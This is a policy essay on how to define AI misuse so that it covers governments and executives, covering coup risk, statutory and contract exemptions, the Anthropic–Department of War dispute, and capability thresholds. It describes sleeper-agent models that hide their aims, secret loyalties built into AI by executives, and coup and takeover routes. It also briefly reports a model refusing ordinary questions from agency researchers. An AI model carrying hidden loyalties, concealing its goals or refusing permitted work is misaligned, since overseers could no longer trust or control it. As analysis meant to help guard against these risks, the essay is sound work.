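Using one word for both threats can mislead people about how much progress a company has made. A company might spend heavily on filters and report, accurately, that it has made its models harder to misuse. Readers could then assume that the risk of a power grab had also fallen.

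Refusals can still make it harder for a chief executive to misuse AI. AI companies keep "helpful-only" models, which have few safeguards, for internal work. If the ordinary model reliably refuses to help with a takeover, an executive who wants such help has to use the helpful-only version, and the company can require approval and keep logs for that one model. If anyone can persuade the ordinary model to help, the company would have to put the same controls on every model. It probably wouldn't do that, because the controls would slow down everyone's work, including the executive's.

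This reply is convincing for flagrant requests, such as help with planning a coup. It is much less convincing when an agency tracks its critics by asking for summaries of articles and lists of associates. Robust refusals and security against insiders hardly affect a government that is doing more of what governments already do.

### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, makes the most detailed argument for counting powerful actors as misusers. They argue that the people most likely to stage a coup with AI are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy. Their argument concerns systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and they describe these systems as far beyond the AI of 2025.

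They start from the premise that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out policy, and workers to keep the economy running. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. AI could remove this check on power in three ways.

The first is **singular loyalty**, in which a leader openly replaces staff with AI systems that obey him. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders, and in a crisis the army might deploy them before anyone has decided how they should respond to illegal orders. A coup wouldn't require a fully automated army, since some have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

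The second is **secret loyalty**. Someone, most likely an executive at a leading AI company, trains systems to serve him while appearing to serve an institution. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Forethought concedes that current deception is basic and easy to discover, but worries more about a time when AI systems do most AI research. An executive could then tell one generation of systems to build the same loyalty into the next, without any employee knowing, until the army buys a system that has it.

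The third is **exclusive access**, where a few people can use capabilities that nobody else has. A company might restrict its best hacking model for good safety reasons but exempt its chief executive, citing productivity. The executive could then use it to take control of military systems, or to develop new weapons without human engineers who might report the project.

These routes also reinforce one another. For example, openly loyal systems inside a company could build hidden loyalties into the products the company sells to the government.

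DeepMind's definition does not cover most versions of all three. An executive who inserts a secret loyalty into a model is the developer, or can at least claim to speak for it. A head of state whose supplier has agreed to build obedient systems is using them as intended. The definition would cover a foreign spy who tampered with a model, or an official who used a model to hack military systems when its terms forbade it.

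The law may miss some of this conduct too. Forethought describes a company that trains its AI systems for engineering work to follow any legal instruction, after managers reject further ethical limits as bad for productivity. The systems would then help to insert secret loyalties, because this isn't necessarily illegal. Forethought therefore wants AI developers to prohibit secret loyalties in their own rules, and to build security that is robust against their own senior executives. It also wants contracts and government rules to state that public AI systems must not serve partisan interests, and that no single person may control enough military AI to stage a coup.

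This is a forecast, and it depends on capabilities and deployments that may not arrive as the authors expect. They rank likely culprits by who would have the access and authority, not by counting cases. But that seems a reasonable way to rank threats that haven't happened yet, and people make similar arguments about novices and biological weapons.

Part of the argument doesn't depend on superhuman AI. Forethought points out that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI labour would let them enforce laws selectively against opponents and watch many more people. The agency that tracks its critics could do this under existing law with an ordinary language model.

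### When does repression become extreme power concentration?

A drafter who wants to cover powerful actors needs a way to describe the harm. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, offer one for the worst cases. They define power, following the sociologist Max Weber, as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours even when others resist. Power concentration becomes extreme when it has three components:

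1. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, which may be economic, political, military or a matter of controlling what people know and believe.
2. The actor uses it to severely disempower a majority of people.
3. The result becomes structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

The definition does not refer to the developer's wishes, require the use to be unlawful or list which actors count as misusers. Stead and Hobbs clearly mean it to cover governments, and they call the recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot.

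The agency seems to meet the first component. Stead and Hobbs give the example of a government that combines its security apparatus with AI to repress its citizens, which closely resembles this case.

The second component is harder. Stead and Hobbs list mass surveillance and targeted political repression as forms of political disempowerment, but they also require that a majority be disempowered. The 20,000 people the agency profiled in the earlier example would be only 0.2 percent of a country of 10 million. One could argue that silencing the main critics disempowers everyone who would have read them, and that those readers might be a majority. That would be difficult to prove, and even a national majority might not be enough, because Stead and Hobbs describe the extreme risk as global.

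The agency does not meet the third component, entrenchment, as long as voters can remove the government or a court can stop the programme. This could change. Stead and Hobbs explain that rulers have always depended on a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, and that loyal AI systems could weaken or displace it. If the agency now needs five analysts instead of 300, there are fewer people who might refuse to take part or talk to a journalist, which is a step towards entrenchment but does not yet amount to it.

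So the agency's conduct is not extreme power concentration, at least not yet. That is a fair result for a definition of extreme cases, and Stead and Hobbs recognise that repressive regimes already cause severe harm and death without meeting it. But the definition is seriously flawed as a trigger for action, because a case meets all three components only when nobody can reverse it, by which time a regulator can no longer do much. Stead and Hobbs intend the framework partly for finding places to intervene, and a regulator using it that way would have to act on the first component, or on early signs of the other two.

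| Case | DeepMind's definition of misuse | "Malicious use" (2018) | Extreme power concentration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A gang uses a model to attack a hospital's network | Yes | Yes | No |
| An agency tracks critics although the vendor's terms forbid it | Yes, if the officials intend harm | Probably | Not yet |
| The same agency has a contract that permits it | No | Probably | Not yet |
| A chief executive gives military AI a secret loyalty to himself | No, or unclear | Yes | Only if he takes power and keeps it |

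Large firms raise a further difficulty, because a firm can gain power over others without breaking a rule or meaning any harm. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. They argue that if governments and industries cannot do without a company's AI infrastructure, the company could use this position to resist regulation and dictate terms. Under DeepMind's scheme, such dominance would at most be a structural risk.

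Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* takes nearly the opposite approach. He counts any existential catastrophe as misuse if it results mainly from human decisions rather than from AI systems acting against their operators. His scenarios include wars between great powers, worldwide totalitarianism, a monopolist that manipulates the media to escape regulation, and companies that rush unreliable AI into medicine and public administration until society can no longer cope. Nobody in the last scenario is trying to cause harm, so Martin's definition drops both the intent requirement and the limits on who can be a misuser.

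A rule could cover a large firm that deliberately uses its own model to break into a competitor's systems or deceive a regulator, and leave market dominance itself to competition law.

### The case for leaving powerful actors out

Supporters of a narrow definition have several good arguments, starting with the number of possible attackers. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, Kyle Chan writes that a few hundred dollars buys access to frontier models, which individuals, terrorist networks and criminal organisations might abuse. Qi Haotian and Zheng Lefeng both add that it is hard to trace an attack to those who carried it out. A government can threaten another government, whose officials can be identified, with retaliation, but such threats mean little to an anonymous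 group that doesn't expect to be found. Shah and colleagues likewise argue that laws, police forces and the fear of prison are fairly effective at preventing deliberate severe harm, and that AI could make them less effective by giving more people the ability to cause it.

Attacks are also easier to specify. A developer can describe what a request for help with a pathogen or malware looks like and train a filter to recognise it. Forethought, which disagrees about which actors matter, concedes that some conduct on the way to a coup is continuous with legal activities such as lobbying. It adds that some patterns may become visible only over many sessions. A vendor that tried to block such conduct would have to judge its customers' politics, which many people would not want an AI company to do.

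Governments are already constrained by constitutions, courts, elections and human rights treaties, while a misuse definition may be the only rule written specifically for criminals who use chatbots. Including governments in the definition could duplicate those constraints or, worse, leave a company's policy team to decide questions that belong in a constitutional court.

Finally, governments may refuse to adopt a definition that counts their own conduct as misuse. Zheng argues in Brookings that the United States and China can cooperate against non-state actors because neither has to restrain its own AI development. Qi wants cooperation to focus on specific dangers, such as cyber intrusion and biological misuse, so that the two countries don't first have to agree about political values. Chan proposes common safety guidelines for models, so that attackers can't pick whichever country's model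 has the weakest safeguards. These proposals would probably fail if the definition of misuse included the surveillance of dissidents.

Probability estimates can support the narrow view too. Martin rated worldwide totalitarianism as less plausible than a catastrophic war, and thought a moderate increase in authoritarianism was more likely but not an existential risk. He describes his scores as initial intuitions, so they are weak evidence. Moderate authoritarianism would still be bad for the people living under it.

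The argument that other rules already cover governments and large firms is probably the weakest of these. Legal checks work because people enforce them, and Forethought worries about AI replacing those people. A coup also attacks the checks themselves. Ordinary rules also barely cover a chief executive who quietly changes what a model is loyal to.

The argument that attackers are more numerous is better, but it concerns how to divide attention and doesn't show that powerful actors deserve none. Qi himself writes in Brookings that state and non-state domains "are not insulated from one another", since models, data and people move between them. Martin warns of a more direct connection, in which surveillance necessary against rogue actors expands until it supports totalitarian rule. A narrow definition could make this more likely by requiring more monitoring of the public while exempting the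 people who do it.

### The UN's terrorism convention

The best evidence about adoption comes from the UN negotiations on a comprehensive convention on international terrorism. They have been going on since 2000, and members still disagree about whether the convention should cover the conduct of states.

The United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee established by General Assembly resolution 51/210* (2013) contains the draft. Article 2 applies to "any person" who unlawfully and intentionally causes death, serious injury or serious damage in order to intimidate a population or compel a government to act. This wording does not distinguish states from other actors, but Article 3, which is still in dispute, would exclude armed forces during an armed conflict. It would also exclude what a state's military forces do in their official duties, "inasmuch as they are governed by other rules of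 international law".

In 2002 the Organization of the Islamic Conference proposed a version that excludes the same official duties only if they are "in conformity with international law". Suppose soldiers in peacetime, acting under orders, bomb a building in a foreign city to frighten its inhabitants. International law forbids this, and therefore governs it, so the first version would seem to exclude the bombing from the convention. The second version would cover it, because the bombing doesn't conform to international law. In 2013 delegates were still discussing whether "inasmuch as" meant "because" or "to the extent that".

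Some delegations argued that a comprehensive convention had to include "State terrorism". Cuba and Nicaragua had proposed adding officials who direct troops or armed groups to commit the listed offences. Others replied that the convention was a law enforcement instrument about individual criminals, and that other law already dealt with state military action. Supporters of narrow definitions of AI misuse make almost the same argument.

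The negotiations have made little progress. A working group met twice in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism*. Some delegations condemned "State-led" terrorism, and a number thought it was too early to convene a treaty conference because states still differed on key concepts. The General Assembly then recommended another working group for its 2026 session, according to the United Nations page for that session.

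This is decent, though limited, evidence that arguing about state conduct can hold up an agreement for a very long time. The delegates also disagree about exempting non-state actors, because some governments want to distinguish people fighting foreign occupation from terrorists, and that dispute might have blocked the convention anyway. Moreover, states haven't adopted the compromise text that the negotiations' coordinator proposed in 2007, even though it excludes much of what state forces do.

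A narrow scope has worked better in treaties about particular acts. States adopted conventions on terrorist bombings in 1997 and nuclear terrorism in 2005, and according to the United Nations report, the disputed exclusions largely follow the wording of those two treaties. The two treaties may have succeeded because they named a specific act as well as leaving out state forces. A treaty on AI-assisted biological attacks might therefore be feasible even if a general treaty on AI misuse is not.

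Governments sometimes accept limits on themselves. Zheng's Brookings essay gives two examples. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was aimed mainly at states, but it led to controls that also kept nuclear materials from terrorists. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, though Zheng calls this largely symbolic. These agreements may have been possible because neither required a government to accept that it might be a criminal.

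The comparison is also much weaker outside diplomacy. Several delegations wanted to adopt the terrorism convention by consensus, which in effect lets a few determined governments block it. A legislature needs only a majority to pass a law, and an AI company can change its usage policy without asking any government, though it may lose government customers.

### Options for a drafter

One option is a single definition covering any person or organisation, "including a developer or a public authority", that intentionally uses an AI system to cause one of the listed harms. This treats the same conduct the same way whoever is responsible, and would cover the agency with a permissive contract as long as the list includes harms to civil liberties. But police and armies also harm people on purpose, so once the developer's wishes are no longer the standard, the drafter needs another way to separate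 misuse from legitimate force. International human rights law is a better standard than national law, and the Islamic Conference's wording shows how to refer to international law in a few words, but a vendor's review team would find human rights law difficult to apply.

An actor-neutral definition also doesn't ensure that anyone will be willing to enforce it. For example, a safety team with a clear rule against abuse by the chief executive may still report to him.

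The drafter could instead write two definitions. One would cover users who act against the developer's rules, much as DeepMind's does. The other would cover people who abuse power they are authorised to hold, such as officials with a contract and executives with full access. The drafter could then attach suitable duties to each. Filters and account bans would deal with ordinary users. For authorised people, Forethought suggests contract terms that a government can't change alone, outside audits for secret loyalties, and regular checks of usage logs against each user's role and duties.

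Some cases will meet both definitions. A group of hackers may work for an intelligence service on some days and for itself on others, and investigators may not know at first whom it was working for. The drafter should let both sets of duties apply until investigators find out. A bigger risk is that a company will write the first definition, postpone the second because it is harder, and never return to it.

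The remaining option is to keep the definition narrow and say what it leaves out. The proposed preamble to the United Nations draft has useful wording for this. It states that leaving certain actions out of the convention "does not condone or make lawful otherwise unlawful acts", and that other laws may still allow prosecution. An AI company could similarly state, for example, that its misuse figures exclude uses it has authorised and are not evidence about those uses. This would take almost no effort, and it would correct the false impression that better filters have reduced the risk of a power grab.

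In an international agreement, governments would probably accept no more than a narrow definition of misuse that states what it leaves out. A company has less excuse for stopping there because it can write a second definition itself, and two definitions seem better for most developers.

The company should also name in the statement who checks the uses it excludes. It can name the courts for a government customer in a country where they are independent, but for its own chief executive it would have to name someone he cannot dismiss.

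## Writing exemptions for government use and for a company's own use

A short exemption can undo a broad definition. Suppose a statute forbids "any person or organisation, including a public authority" to use AI to intimidate people for their political views, but a later clause exempts national security activities. An agency that tracks its critics can then avoid the statute by calling them a security concern, so the definition no longer restrains the public authorities most likely to break it.

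Drafters need exemptions because police officers, soldiers and safety researchers do things that would be crimes or policy violations if other people did them. A law that ignored this would probably never pass. How much an exemption weakens the law depends mostly on who decides whether a use qualifies and whether that decision is recorded.

### The EU AI Act's two kinds of exemption

The EU AI Act contains a very wide exemption for governments and a much narrower one. The wide one, in Article 2(3), covers AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a private contractor working for an intelligence service is exempt too. The Act does not define national security.

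The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the exemption. Under Recital 24 of the Act's explanatory preamble, a military system falls under the Act again if anyone uses it, even temporarily, for law enforcement or another civilian purpose. A vendor that sells one product for both military and civilian purposes also has to comply. The Act therefore still covers a general-purpose model sold on the open market, but it may not cover a system that an agency uses only for security work.

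The narrower exemption is in Article 5, which bans police from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, among other practices. Police may still use them to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow it, and a court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start at once but must request approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the data. They must also notify two regulators of every use.

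If officials wanted to use live cameras to identify critics at a demonstration, the police could not do it, because identifying demonstrators is not on the AI Act's list of permitted uses. An intelligence service could use the same software and cameras exclusively for national security, and the Act would not require a judge's approval, a notice to regulators or the deletion of any data, though other laws might. A government therefore has some choice over which rules apply, because it can decide which agency does the work.

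The EU's legislators had a reason for this clause, since the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, but they could arguably have written it more narrowly. In 2020, in Privacy International's case against the British government, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law still applied when a state ordered phone companies to hand data to its intelligence services. The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" makes it harder to use similar reasoning against a company that supplies AI.

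### Lawful activity and international law

California's SB 53 has a shorter exemption. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A developer therefore doesn't have to assess the risk that the US military will lawfully use its model in an operation that kills hundreds of people. The clause is there partly because the US Constitution gives states little power to regulate the federal government. It does not exempt California's own police or a foreign army.

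The word "lawful" seems to keep illegal federal conduct in scope, but the developer has to apply it in advance. It would have to tell a state regulator in writing that it expects a federal agency to break the law, while the agency's lawyers maintain that everything is legal. Few companies would do this when the agency is their customer.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires each state that joins to apply it to AI activities "undertaken by public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf". States have more freedom in how they treat other private companies, but must still "address" the risks from them in a way that fits the convention's purpose. This focus on governments is nearly the opposite of the narrow misuse definitions that cover only private attackers.

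The convention lets states exempt much of what they might do to their critics. A state "shall not be required to apply" it to activities that protect national security interests, and national defence is entirely outside its scope. The security exemption applies only if the activities are consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Secretly profiling people because they criticise the government would probably fail that condition. But the convention sets up no court to decide this, so the state is the first to judge its own conduct.

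For most European states, the European Court of Human Rights can sometimes provide the check. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), it accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk for national security. It still found that the British system violated the right to privacy, partly because a government minister, rather than someone independent of the government, approved the warrants. The same exemption would give much less protection to critics of a government outside the court's jurisdiction.

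### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Governments have sometimes accepted a broad definition that covers their own conduct. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, states promise never to develop, hold or use chemical weapons, and each must also forbid people and companies on its territory from doing so.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose. They include any toxic chemical "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and "law enforcement including domestic riot control". The convention also lists particular chemicals, but these lists mainly determine what states must declare and inspectors must check.

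A definition by purpose covers things that no list could sensibly ban. Water companies use chlorine every day, but chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon. International investigators concluded in 2023 that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Similarly, it would make no sense to ban a language model that summarises articles, but a definition by purpose can cover its harmful uses.

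Most of the dispute is about the exemption for law enforcement, a term the Chemical Weapons Convention does not define. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol based on fentanyl, and more than 120 hostages died. States disagreed for almost two decades about whether the exemption allowed police to use such drugs. In 2021 they voted, over the opposition of Russia and some other members, that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement purposes.

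Tear gas poses a different problem, because police may use it on a crowd but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. The same canister can therefore be legal or illegal depending on where someone throws it, so an investigator has to establish the circumstances as well as the chemical. Inspectors have found tear gas in samples that Ukraine collected from its trenches.

The convention's test of types and quantities would be useful in an AI exemption. If an agency says it is investigating ten people who have threatened officials, but its logs show that it profiled 20,000, the quantity isn't consistent with the purpose, whatever the agency says about its intentions. The comparison is weaker for verification. Inspectors can measure a stockpile and watch workers destroy it, but misuse of an AI model leaves no stockpile, and a government can copy the model's files.

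| Exemption | Main condition | Who decides first | Record of exempt use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | The use is exclusively military, defence or national security | The government or its contractor | None under the Act |
| EU AI Act, Article 5, live facial recognition | The use is strictly necessary for a listed purpose | A court or independent authority | Police notify two regulators of each use |
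| California SB 53 | The federal activity is lawful | The developer, in its risk assessment | None |
| Council of Europe convention | The activity follows international law and respects democratic institutions | The government | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, law enforcement | The types and quantities fit the purpose | The government, though other states can challenge it | States declare which riot control chemicals they hold |

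### What Anthropic and the Department of War disagreed about

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) fought over the wording of a contract exemption. The most detailed public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

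US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic exempted the Department of Defense from much of its ordinary usage policy. By January 2026 the Department's terms allowed it to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, which Anthropic would treat as misuse by most other customers. Two prohibitions remained, on "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

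In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the Department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused.

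The Department has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore about what the contract would permit. "All lawful uses" would have permitted a lot, since no US statute bans autonomous weapons as such. A 2023 Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Department can change its own directive.

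American law also leaves room for large-scale surveillance. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Department of Defense, told a senator that it bought commercial phone location data and didn't think it needed a warrant to do so. A capable model could combine such data into profiles of almost everyone, and each step might be legal.

### Each side's case

Anthropic made this argument about surveillance in its negotiations with the Department. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake would be. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he also accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

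The Department's best argument is that military officials should decide how the military uses AI, because they answer to an elected president, to Congress and to the courts, and a company's executives don't. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden operations, commanders would have to plan around every list. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that uncertainty arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology", but he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

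Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said that in a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders told him the Department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions. This would be a bad arrangement in a war, even if both sides acted in good faith. Michael also wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation.

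Judge Lin found no support for that second fear. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Department, the company cannot access the model, alter it or shut it down, and it cannot see the Department's prompts. The two prohibitions were purely contractual, and they were weaker than the public argument suggested because Anthropic had no direct way to discover that officials had broken them.

The Department's case is a convincing reason to buy from another company, which Anthropic never disputed its right to do, but a less convincing defence of "all lawful uses". The case relies on democratic control, which works through laws, and Amodei's point was that legislators had not yet written the relevant ones. Still, a private company is a poor substitute for a legislature, and another vendor could easily have a worse list of restrictions. Congress could settle both questions with a statute on surveillance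 and autonomous weapons.

### Two court rulings and the present position

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The two courts that reviewed these actions reached different results.

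The statute known as Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. Judge Lin pointed out that the Department kept negotiating after it made the designation. On 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". Lin's ruling left the government free to choose its vendors, and National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* notes that nobody has to keep using Anthropic's products.

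The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under that law 2–1. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought it was enough that Claude might fail to cooperate during an operation, even without a hostile motive. The dissenting judge thought the statute required malice.

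The appeals court relied on two incidents that look less serious in Lin's order. In the first, Claude refused to answer some questions from researchers at a federal agency, which Lin identified as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. In the second, Anthropic allegedly objected to an operation. According to Steptoe's summary, the company said the operation would violate its terms, but Lin found that the record did not show what an unnamed executive had questioned, and that Amodei had confirmed he had no objection.

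Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No decision on the request had been reported by 20 November 2026, so the September ruling stands.

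That day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's models were "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two prohibitions in the court record, though he may have been describing how he thought Anthropic would interpret those prohibitions.

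Under the September ruling, a vendor that limits US military use risks losing its contract, and the government may also be able to exclude it from the supply chain without showing bad intent. Companies will probably write wider exemptions into their usage policies as a result. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department's other vendors had never raised the same concerns.

### The developer's own staff

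Companies also exempt themselves, usually by writing a policy about customers that says little about their own staff. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, is unusual because it mentions the chief executive. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that "even malicious employees" with the highest level of access could not use AI to cause catastrophe. This would probably require an internal usage policy and controls that stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it.

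The recommendation applies only once AI can automate research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research has probably doubled the pace of progress. The recommendations at the lower thresholds, for chemical and biological weapons, deal with people who use the company's products or steal or tamper with its models.

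Anthropic also presents the clause about the chief executive as advice to the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. Its own plan at this threshold is to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for "concerning behavior by insiders", among other problems. The plan doesn't mention the chief executive. The recommendation could become firmer if Anthropic were clearly ahead of its competitors, because Anthropic would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "along the lines of" its advice to the industry. It would also delay development if necessary, for as long as it believed it had a significant lead.

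It would be safer to install the controls while boards and senior executives still have some power. Stead and Hobbs note that company leaders must rely on these people until AI can do most of the work, so there is a case for waiting. But a chief executive whose AI systems can replace the research staff is in a much better position to block an internal usage policy, or to choose who enforces it.

It may also be hard to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of it, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgment than it would like. Under the current policy, the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision on each risk assessment, so the chief executive helps decide when controls on the chief executive become necessary.

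In May 2025, Anthropic had also narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against the theft of model weights. Under version 2.2 of its policy, the standard no longer had to protect against "sophisticated insiders". The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that these people were more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft, and that few employees were capable of theft. The standard also covered a threshold for AI research, where the main danger was sabotage by the AI itself.

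This reasoning is fairly good for the threats it covers, since one dishonest engineer adds little to the danger from thousands of novices. It wouldn't work for power concentration, where a single insider can be the whole threat. Anthropic first applied the standard to a model eight days after the change, so a critic could suspect that the company narrowed the standard to meet it. The published reasons don't cover the timing.

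OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only in part. It applies to released models and "in some cases internally with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms", which in practice means a model that escapes its controls. SB 53 is broader. It requires large developers to address catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. For internal use, OpenAI covers only the risk that the statute gives as an example, at least in this document. Even the statute would miss most abuse by executives, because its definition of catastrophic risk mainly covers weapons and models acting without human oversight.

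OpenAI's measures against insider threats include screening staff, monitoring for unusual activity and requiring several people to approve access to the model weights. These should help against a spy or a thief, but the people who approve access work for the chief executive.

The EU AI Act has a similar but smaller gap. Recital 97 says that the duties on general-purpose models should not apply to a developer's purely internal use if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. The most powerful models, those with systemic risk, do not get this exemption.

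### Choosing the words of an exemption

A drafter first has to choose between exempting lawful use and authorised use. An exemption for lawful use lets elected legislators set the limit, but it fails where the law is out of date or the government controls the courts. An exemption for authorised use can be stricter than the law, as Anthropic's terms were, but it gives no protection when the people using the system, such as a chief executive, can authorise themselves. A list of permitted purposes, like the one in Article 5, is harder to interpret broadly than either "lawful" or "authorised", and a drafter can require that a use be both lawful and on the list.

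Someone other than the person who wants a use should certify that it qualifies for an exemption. For police this could be a judge, and for an intelligence agency an inspector with a security clearance. In a company it could be a board committee whose members the chief executive cannot remove. Independent approval takes time, which was the reasonable part of Michael's complaint about calling Anthropic during an operation. The AI Act's 24-hour rule largely solves this problem by letting officials act first and justify the use within a day. The rule works better for surveillance than for weapons, because officials can stop surveillance if approval is refused but cannot undo a strike.

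Time limits are useful because agencies rarely give up a power voluntarily. If an exemption expires after six months, officials have to explain why they still need it and what they did with it. Renewal could still become a formality, especially if the certifier sees only the agency's own summary.

The drafter should exempt a use from the prohibition but keep the duty to log it. On the Department's version of Claude, a monitor already records a risk score for each prompt, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the scores. The Department has good reasons to withhold records of military operations from a vendor, but weaker reasons to withhold them from a government inspector. How much a log can reveal depends partly on the monitoring, but without a log the inspector has almost nothing to examine.

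A clause that combines these choices might read as follows:

> This prohibition does not apply to a lawful use that serves a purpose listed in the annex and that [an independent body] has approved in writing. Approval lasts six months. The user must log each exempt use, and the approving body may read the log at any time. In an emergency the user may begin without approval but must request it within 24 hours. No approval may cover the use of AI to identify or punish people for their political views.

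The last sentence would exclude the agency that tracks its critics from the exemption, but officials would probably reply that these people are extremists and that their views are irrelevant. The inspector wouldn't need to decide what counts as extremism if the approval covered ten people and the log held 20,000 names.

The governments that most need such a clause are the least likely to accept it, and the clause does nothing if the independent body isn't really independent. A vendor could put a version of it into its contracts instead, but after the September ruling an American vendor has reason to fear the consequences. A company can more easily apply the clause to its own staff, because it needs no government's permission and can do so before its models reach any threshold.

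## Writing a capability threshold

Safeguards that depend on a capability threshold start only when someone decides that a model has reached it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels: a "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could open unprecedented routes. No tester could apply those descriptions directly, so OpenAI also writes a specific threshold for each field. A specific threshold has up to six parts: the task, the threat actor, the actor's resources, the baseline, the size of the uplift and the rule of evidence, which sets how sure the developer must be. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, described earlier, fills in four of them. The task is creating a known threat, the actor is a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background), the baseline is the tools of 2021, and the uplift is "meaningful"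 help. OpenAI doesn't specify how much money, time or equipment the novice has, and it sets out its rule of evidence elsewhere.

OpenAI's wording doesn't specify the resources testers should provide, and this omission can change the result. If one tester gave novices two weeks and a borrowed lab bench, and another gave them six months and a well-equipped laboratory, both would be applying the wording correctly, but they could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

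### Current thresholds, part by part

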